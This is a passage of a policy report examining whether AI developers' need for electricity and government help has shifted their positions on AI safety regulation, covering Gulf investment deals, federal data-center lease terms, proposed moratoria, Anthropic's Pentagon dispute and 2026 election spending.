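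Neither country publicly asked for changes to AI models in exchange for power. European governments can influence safety policies more directly through the European Union's AI Act, which applies to companies that sell models in the EU, wherever they train them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. Access to European customers gave them a reason to sign whether or not they used power from French reactors.

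### Electricity, capital and chips in the same deal

| Case | Electricity | Capital | Chip exports | What the host or investor sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in the UAE | UAE | UAE and American partners | Special US permission | Chips, national access to ChatGPT, a local AI industry |
| Anthropic's 2026 funding rounds | None from the Gulf | MGX, Qatar's fund and many others | Not involved | A financial return; no other terms are public |
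| Campus near Paris | France | UAE, France and companies | Easier access as a US ally | Jobs and support for Mistral |
| Stargate Norway | Norway | Nscale and Aker | Easier access as a US ally | Priority for Norwegian users |

Electricity was probably the least valuable part of the Gulf offer. Even free power would save a 1 GW site only about 1% of its construction cost each year, while the $100 billion that Amodei hoped to tap would pay for two such sites at Stargate's average cost. Power would matter much more if the UAE could supply it years before an American utility, but the first phase has not shown such an advantage.

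Anthropic reversed its position on Gulf money without getting any Gulf electricity, so the need for capital explains the reversal better than the need for energy does. Amodei wrote about staying competitive rather than about electricity. Energy still plays an indirect part, because Anthropic wants the money largely for computing, which needs power.

Chips gave the United States the clearest leverage. The UAE had energy and money to offer but still had to give up AI ties with China to get American technology. France and Norway, as close allies, faced no such demand. An AI developer that wanted to build in the Gulf therefore had to satisfy both the UAE, which wanted its business, and the US government, which could stop the project.

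### Whether any host changed a developer's rules

The hosts obtained investment, computing capacity and access to AI services. None of the announcements records a host asking OpenAI or Anthropic to weaken its safety tests, change its usage policy or drop a public position. The full contracts are secret, and a private request might never appear in them.

Anthropic's decision to accept Gulf money comes closest to a change of position. But the decision concerned the company's own funding, and Amodei made it before MGX joined the February round. According to Amodei, Anthropic approached the investors because it needed capital, not because they had demanded anything. In Emerson's terms, the company made its dependence easier to bear by changing what it was willing to accept.

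OpenAI's promise to make ChatGPT available throughout the UAE gives that government a more direct opportunity to influence the product. A state that helps supply both the electricity and the customers could ask for a version that avoids criticism of its rulers. OpenAI announced no such version with the agreement. If one appeared, researchers could compare its answers with those of the ordinary ChatGPT, which would be much better evidence of that influence than a press release.

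## Tests of whether energy dependence changes positions on AI safety

No foreign host has publicly asked a developer to change its safety rules in return for power. In the United States, President Biden, two members of Congress and a think tank have each openly tried to set such terms. No developer has had to accept them, so the best evidence on whether energy dependence changes positions comes from comparing the companies and from what they did under pressure.

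### The terms in Biden's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites to lease for frontier AI data centers. The sites were meant to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

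Two of the lease terms concerned AI safety directly. One was to "require adherence to technical standards and guidelines for cyber, supply-chain, and physical security", including the security of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model responds. The other required the data centers' owners and operators to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to facilitate joint research on, and evaluations of, AI models developed or run at the site. The evaluations would assess "the national-security or other significant risks of those models".

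Companies would also have to take part in regular assessments of their models' implications for national security, and sell the government access to the models at market rates or better. The two departments could restrict investors on national security grounds, which might have complicated the Emirati investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

As safety rules, these terms were modest. The institute could study a model, but the order gave it no power to stop a company from training or releasing one that did badly. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, so for them the order would mainly have made testing a condition of a lease instead of a promise they could drop. The evaluation term applied to whoever owned or operated the data center, but the order allowed someone else to do the AI work there. A landlord such as Oracle cannot hand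 over OpenAI's models for testing unless its contract with OpenAI allows it.

Trump revoked Biden's broader 2023 order on AI safety on his first day in office but left the infrastructure order in place until July 23, 2025, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. He then replaced it with his own order on data center permits. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the new order still directs agencies to authorize data centers on federal land and offers developers more help. The White House text lists loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements as possible support, and the section offering them includes no test or security standard that a company must meet.

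The revocation is poor evidence that developers objected to the safety terms. Biden's leases would also have required a share of American-made chips and new clean power that matched a data center's electricity use hour by hour. Those terms would probably have cost more than a testing agreement, and the clean power rule conflicted far more with Trump's politics. The Energy Department opened its first competition for a site two months after the revocation, so no company had to decide whether federal land was worth Biden's terms.

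### Faster permits in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, agreed with Biden's basic approach but thought it was too slow for companies and required too little of them on security. In 2025 it proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would help finance power plants and speed up permits for computing clusters of at least 5 GW. In return, companies would commit to protecting their models from theft by China and other adversaries. The government would help them test their defenses and vet their staff.

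IFP argues that competition leads AI developers to spend less on security than the public would want, because a company that spends enough to keep out state-backed hackers risks falling behind rivals that don't. Requiring every company that wants fast power to meet the same security standard would remove this disadvantage. IFP considers quick access to energy the most valuable thing the government can offer. At the revenue assumed earlier, opening a 5 GW cluster six months sooner would be worth $25 billion, enough to cover a lot of security spending.

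The federal government has attached conditions to its help before. Companies that took federal smart-grid money in 2009 had to write cybersecurity plans. Chipmakers subsidized under the 2022 CHIPS Act had to limit their expansion in China, and the Commerce Department can take the money back if they break the terms. But those companies wanted public money, while a developer with private land and its own gas turbines may need nothing from the federal government except an air permit, and states usually issue those.

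The bargain would also cover only part of AI safety. IFP's conditions are meant to keep powerful models away from adversaries. They would not settle how a developer should test a model for dangerous behavior, or whether it should release one. A developer has its own reasons to prevent the theft of its models, so it is easier to persuade on security than on other points.

IFP wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over industry. For example, the president could order turbine makers to fill data centers' orders first. Other buyers, including utilities, would then wait longer for equipment that is already scarce. In 2026 the Pentagon considered using the same law against an AI developer.

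### A national halt until Congress acts

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on AI data centers. Sanders released his bill in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez's office announced the House version on June 24 (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, argues that a pause would give democracy a chance to catch up with AI.

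The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws that meet certain conditions and expressly ends the moratorium. The laws would have to require the government to approve AI products before their release and make sure that the products do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to prevent job losses from AI, share the companies' wealth with the public, keep electricity bills from rising and let communities reject data centers.

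No developer could meet these conditions by making its own models safer, so the bill would reward lobbying for a new law more than careful testing. Developers might support a safety law they would otherwise oppose if it were the only way to resume construction, or they might spend their lobbying money on repealing the moratorium.

The halt would hurt some developers more than others. A company with many running data centers could keep using them, though it could not upgrade them. A company that had yet to build most of its capacity would fall behind. In April 2026 OpenAI had only one American Stargate site running, while Google already had many data centers. If the bill came close to passing, comparing their reactions would reveal a good deal about how much electricity matters to their politics.

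The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, to discourage companies from moving abroad. It quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI down and cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause, but both men made this conditional on others slowing down too. The export ban would put pressure on allies that depend on American chips, but less on China, which already faces limits on buying them and makes some of its own.

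According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), the bill is unlikely to advance in either house. It will lapse in early January 2027 with this Congress's other unfinished bills.

### Whether power is a good place to attach safety conditions

A gigawatt data center is hard to hide and takes a year or more to build, so inspectors can find it before anyone trains a model there. A court can enforce the terms of a lease, which is usually not true of a company's published safety policy. Because delays are so expensive, a government that can shorten them can offer a company far more than a testing agreement would cost it.

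Conditions on the use of federal sites work only if other ways of getting power are slower, and xAI built faster on private land in Memphis than anyone has on the federal sites. A developer with that choice would have no reason to accept extra terms. Trump's order further weakened the incentive by offering faster permits without those terms.

People who think AI is already advancing too fast have another reason to object to a bargain like IFP's, which lets developers build faster in exchange for security. A 5 GW cluster that opens early also brings forward the more capable models that make the security necessary. A law that regulates AI models directly avoids this problem and applies to developers wherever they train their models. For example, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, whether or not they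 need a permit.

A department that can withhold land until a company tests its models could also withhold it until the company drops a safeguard. Anyone designing such conditions has to consider what an administration less friendly to AI safety would ask for. Biden's conditions lasted only 190 days before his successor removed them.

### Five developers compared

If energy dependence determined positions on AI safety, developers with similar electricity needs would hold similar positions. The power figures below count different things, such as plans, contracts and running plants, so they give only a rough idea of each company's needs.

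| Developer | Power | Help it seeks or uses | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Preemption and federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly rents; over 9 GW planned at American Stargate sites | Federal permits and connections, a wider tax credit, chip exports to the UAE | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead; supported the RAISE Act once it was signed | Asked for relief from state AI laws in 2025 |
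| Anthropic | Mostly rents; 15 GW of computing under contract | Federal land, permits and power lines | Endorsed SB 53 before it passed; welcomed the RAISE Act | Opposed a ban on state laws without federal rules; drafted a federal bill in 2026 that would override some state laws |
| Google | Mostly owns; nearly 3.6 GW from Constellation's reactors alone | Federal loans and approvals for its suppliers | No public endorsement of either | Asked for relief from state AI laws in 2025 |
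| Meta | Mostly owns; nuclear deals for up to 6.6 GW by 2035 | Federal loans and approvals for its suppliers | Called SB 53 a positive step once it was signed | Belongs to a coalition that promotes Trump's AI Action Plan |
| xAI | Owns; about 1.2 GW of permitted gas turbines at Southaven | State air permits and exemptions | No public endorsement of either; sued California over a separate law on training data | No prominent public campaign |

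OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful pair to compare. They both mostly rent their data centers, need many gigawatts within a few years, and asked the Trump administration for nearly the same help with electricity in 2025. Yet that year OpenAI sought relief from state AI laws, while Anthropic endorsed one such law and fought the attempt to block them all. Google and OpenAI differ much more in how they get power, since Google can buy whole energy companies and OpenAI relies on the owners of the data centers it rents, but both asked for relief from state AI laws in the same month.

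Both comparisons count against a simple energy explanation. They fit better with a narrower one, in which developers' positions may depend on their need for one politician's goodwill. Electricity would be only one reason for that need. OpenAI has depended on the president personally in a way that Anthropic has not, first for the launch of Stargate at the White House and then for permission to build in the UAE.

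Five companies are also too few for firm conclusions. Anthropic differs from the other four on state safety laws, but it also differs from them in many other ways, including its founders, customers and investors. Any of these could explain its position equally well.

### What changed as their needs grew

A company's history is a better test than a single comparison, because its founders and culture stay much the same while its need for power grows. OpenAI's record at first seems to fit the energy explanation. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "an effective global regulatory framework", a phrase that Sanders's bill quotes. In May 2025, four months after the Stargate launch, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

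But the shift began before Stargate. In August 2024, when Biden was still president and OpenAI had not yet asked Trump for anything, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Google and Meta also opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, during the same summer that xAI was setting up gas turbines in Memphis to avoid waiting for grid power. Musk needed local regulators to tolerate the turbines, but they had no say over California's bill.

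OpenAI's later record is some evidence against such an effect. Its power needs grew throughout 2025, yet in December it spoke in favor of New York's RAISE Act, although Trump had just signed an order against state AI laws. A company that feared for its federal permits could easily have stayed silent. But OpenAI risked little by supporting the bill, because lawmakers had softened it and New York's governor had already signed it.

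Anthropic's clearest change came in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test models and report such a risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

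Safety advocates disliked the draft. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns. Anthropic replied that the draft contained proposals it had promoted since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it admitted was not precise enough.

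Three months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that governments should "ultimately have a way to slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. The draft would let officials do so only if they showed that the harm was imminent. Its treatment of state laws is less of a reversal than it looks, because in 2025 Anthropic objected to blocking state laws while there were no federal ones, and the draft would have created federal laws.

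Anthropic's need for computing grew enormously between those two years, so the timing fits an energy explanation. But nobody has reported that a utility, landlord or official asked for a weaker bill. Financial pressure is a more plausible link. By mid-2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of data center leases that had not yet begun. If they last 15 years on average, it will eventually owe about $21 billion a year, or over $5 billion a quarter, even while the government is keeping its newest model off the market. Older models would still bring in revenue, but fixed costs this large give a company a reason to want a high threshold for blocking models, even without a threat. Much more of the lease money goes to chips and buildings than to electricity, so this is only partly an effect of energy.

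### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The hardest test of Anthropic's positions came from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In January 2026, Lawfare reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, which was negotiating to put its Claude models on a military platform, accepted this except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. In late February, according to Mondaq, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act or to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

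Amodei refused, and within days Hegseth had dropped the first threat and carried out the second. His announcement would have barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though the formal restrictions were narrower. The letters labeling the company a supply-chain risk, dated March 3, relied on two procurement laws that Congress wrote to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and no government had used the label against an American company before, according to Quartz (2026). The administration also planned to cut all federal ties with Anthropic. A California judge had already blocked that plan when an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

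The courts have since reached different conclusions. In August the California judge found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with the majority writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the full appeals court will probably rehear the case, judging by its past decisions.

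The government's documented tools are contract terms, the threat under the Defense Production Act, the two procurement laws and the planned federal ban. Electricity, land and permits are not among them. The closest overlap is in timing. The other large developers signed the White House's ratepayer pledge on March 4, the day after the date on the Pentagon's letters. Anthropic did not sign, but the pledge gave signers no permits or grid connections, so Anthropic lost no power by not signing.

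Hegseth's first announcement could have indirectly reduced Anthropic's access to electricity, because Amazon, Google and SpaceX all work for the military and all supply Anthropic with computing. If they had been forced to choose between the two, Anthropic might have lost most of its data centers at once. Instead, its supply grew. If the administration applied pressure in private, it did not stop SpaceX, a major military contractor, from renting Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1 in May, two months after the letters. By October, Anthropic had 15 GW under contract.

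Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence against the idea that a developer that needs electricity must give in to Washington. Anthropic refused even though the government cared intensely about the demand, could easily check whether the company complied, and had influence over permits, loans and federal land. OpenAI, whose electricity needs were similar, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic broke down.

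The case is a limited test. Officials may have avoided using energy to pressure Anthropic because it gave them little leverage. States issue many of the permits, Anthropic's landlords hold them, and a delay would also have hurt Amazon or Google. A developer that owned its sites and was waiting for a federal lease would be easier to pressure. The dispute was also about how the military may use Claude, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would defend its tests for catastrophic risks as stubbornly.

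### Money in the 2026 elections

People connected with OpenAI and Anthropic also funded opposing sides in the midterm elections, mainly through super PACs. These groups can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state AI laws | Stronger safeguards |
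| Known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit arm; Dario Amodei, $1 million of his own |
| Reported resources | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025 | Over $80 million raised by the nonprofit by June 2026 |
| Race for New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

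The two columns are not directly comparable. Anthropic gave its money to Public First Action, a nonprofit that Axios (2026) describes as tied to three super PACs, on the condition that the group not use it to influence any candidate's election. This restriction is weaker than it sounds because the gift can pay for policy work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund, freeing their money for other uses. Still, Anthropic's first $20 million was at most a quarter of what the nonprofit had raised by the end of June, based on the total in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman gave as an individual, so his gifts show what OpenAI's president wants, which may differ from the company's official position.

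Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to figures that *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed Bores, therefore gained no ally from his defeat. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two super PAC networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, about 42% of everything they spent in the primaries. That total is slightly lower than Stan's figures imply.

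After that the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, which Sledge's sources attribute to public anger about AI and data centers. Leading the Future spent the most in a close race on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whom it backed with $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the other Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, but it was a bad year for their party, so their losses are weak evidence of the money's effect.

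The South Carolina race suggests that electricity can affect AI regulation without changing any developer's position. Leading the Future wanted the candidate as an ally on AI rules, and her opponent attacked her over data centers. If voters connect the two issues, a developer's unpopular power projects can weaken candidates who share its views on safety laws.

The need for electricity does not explain the donors' choices well. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests in many software startups, most of which will never need a gigawatt of power. Their $50 million equals half of Leading the Future's initial funds. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition and want faster grid connections, but their leaders funded opposite sides on AI rules.

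### Rival explanations

Investors' interests explain some of these positions better than the need for electricity does. Venture capitalists with money in hundreds of companies have reason to oppose rules that differ from state to state, whether or not those companies need data centers. Anthropic has sold shares worth tens of billions of dollars and has filed for a stock market listing, so it now has to answer to people who would lose money if the government blocked a model. That is consistent with the high threshold in its draft bill, but less so with the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic risked losing federal customers just before its largest private funding round.

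Government customers were worth less than the publicity suggested. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, so it could afford to lose its contract. It might have acted differently if the military had supplied a third of its revenue. Other companies may have accepted the Pentagon's terms to keep government customers, though some may have had no objection to the terms.

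Competition can lead a large developer to support strict rules that hold back smaller rivals. It can also lead the developer to resist any rule that applies to it alone, and Amodei made a version of this argument when he defended taking Gulf money. Competition also explains the underinvestment in security that IFP describes, without reference to politics. But it affects OpenAI and Anthropic in much the same way, so it cannot by itself explain why they disagreed about state laws.

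The simplest explanation for that disagreement is conviction. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly out of concern about AI safety, and it was already more favorable than OpenAI to SB 1047 in 2024, before either company had asked Trump for help with electricity. Anthropic also accepted losses in the Pentagon dispute, which is better evidence of conviction than a statement. Even there a commercial motive is possible, since Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer and would have lost staff and customers who chose it for that reason by backing down. Its leaked draft also shows that conviction does not determine all of its positions.

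The need for energy may still affect developers' positions alongside these motives. It increases the capital a developer needs, which gives investors more influence, and it brings executives into regular contact with officials who also make AI policy. These effects would be gradual, and there would be no single demand that could serve as evidence of them.

### Evidence that could show a causal effect

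The most direct evidence would be a document that mentions both electricity and AI safety. Federal leases at Savannah River or Paducah could contain testing or security terms, or promises about how the government may use the models. Emails between energy officials and a developer's policy staff might show that someone raised a pending AI bill while discussing a permit. Drafts of a company's comments on such a bill might show that a demand or a softer passage appeared right after a meeting about electricity.

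Lawsuits are a likely way for such records to become public. The California judge ruled on a claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its views. A developer that suspected the same motive behind a delayed permit could bring a similar case, but few companies would want to, because the permit would remain delayed during the lawsuit. Public records requests are cheaper, though agencies can withhold trade secrets and internal advice.

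Without documents that show a developer's motives, the next best evidence is timing. Researchers would need an event, unrelated to AI policy, that suddenly made one developer more dependent on the government for power. They could then compare changes in that developer's position on AI safety with changes in its rivals' positions over the same months. If they all shifted together, a new bill or a new Congress would be a more likely cause than energy dependence.

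One such comparison will soon be possible. G42's exemption from individual chip licenses is due to expire on April 6, 2027, and OpenAI's site in the UAE needs those chips. Congress will probably be debating AI safety bills around the same time. If OpenAI moved toward the administration's view before April while Google and Anthropic did not, dependence on Washington could plausibly explain the change, though OpenAI would be depending on it for chips rather than electricity. A better test of energy dependence would require a developer waiting for a federal lease, and none of the five has been publicly named as a tenant on the Energy Department's land.
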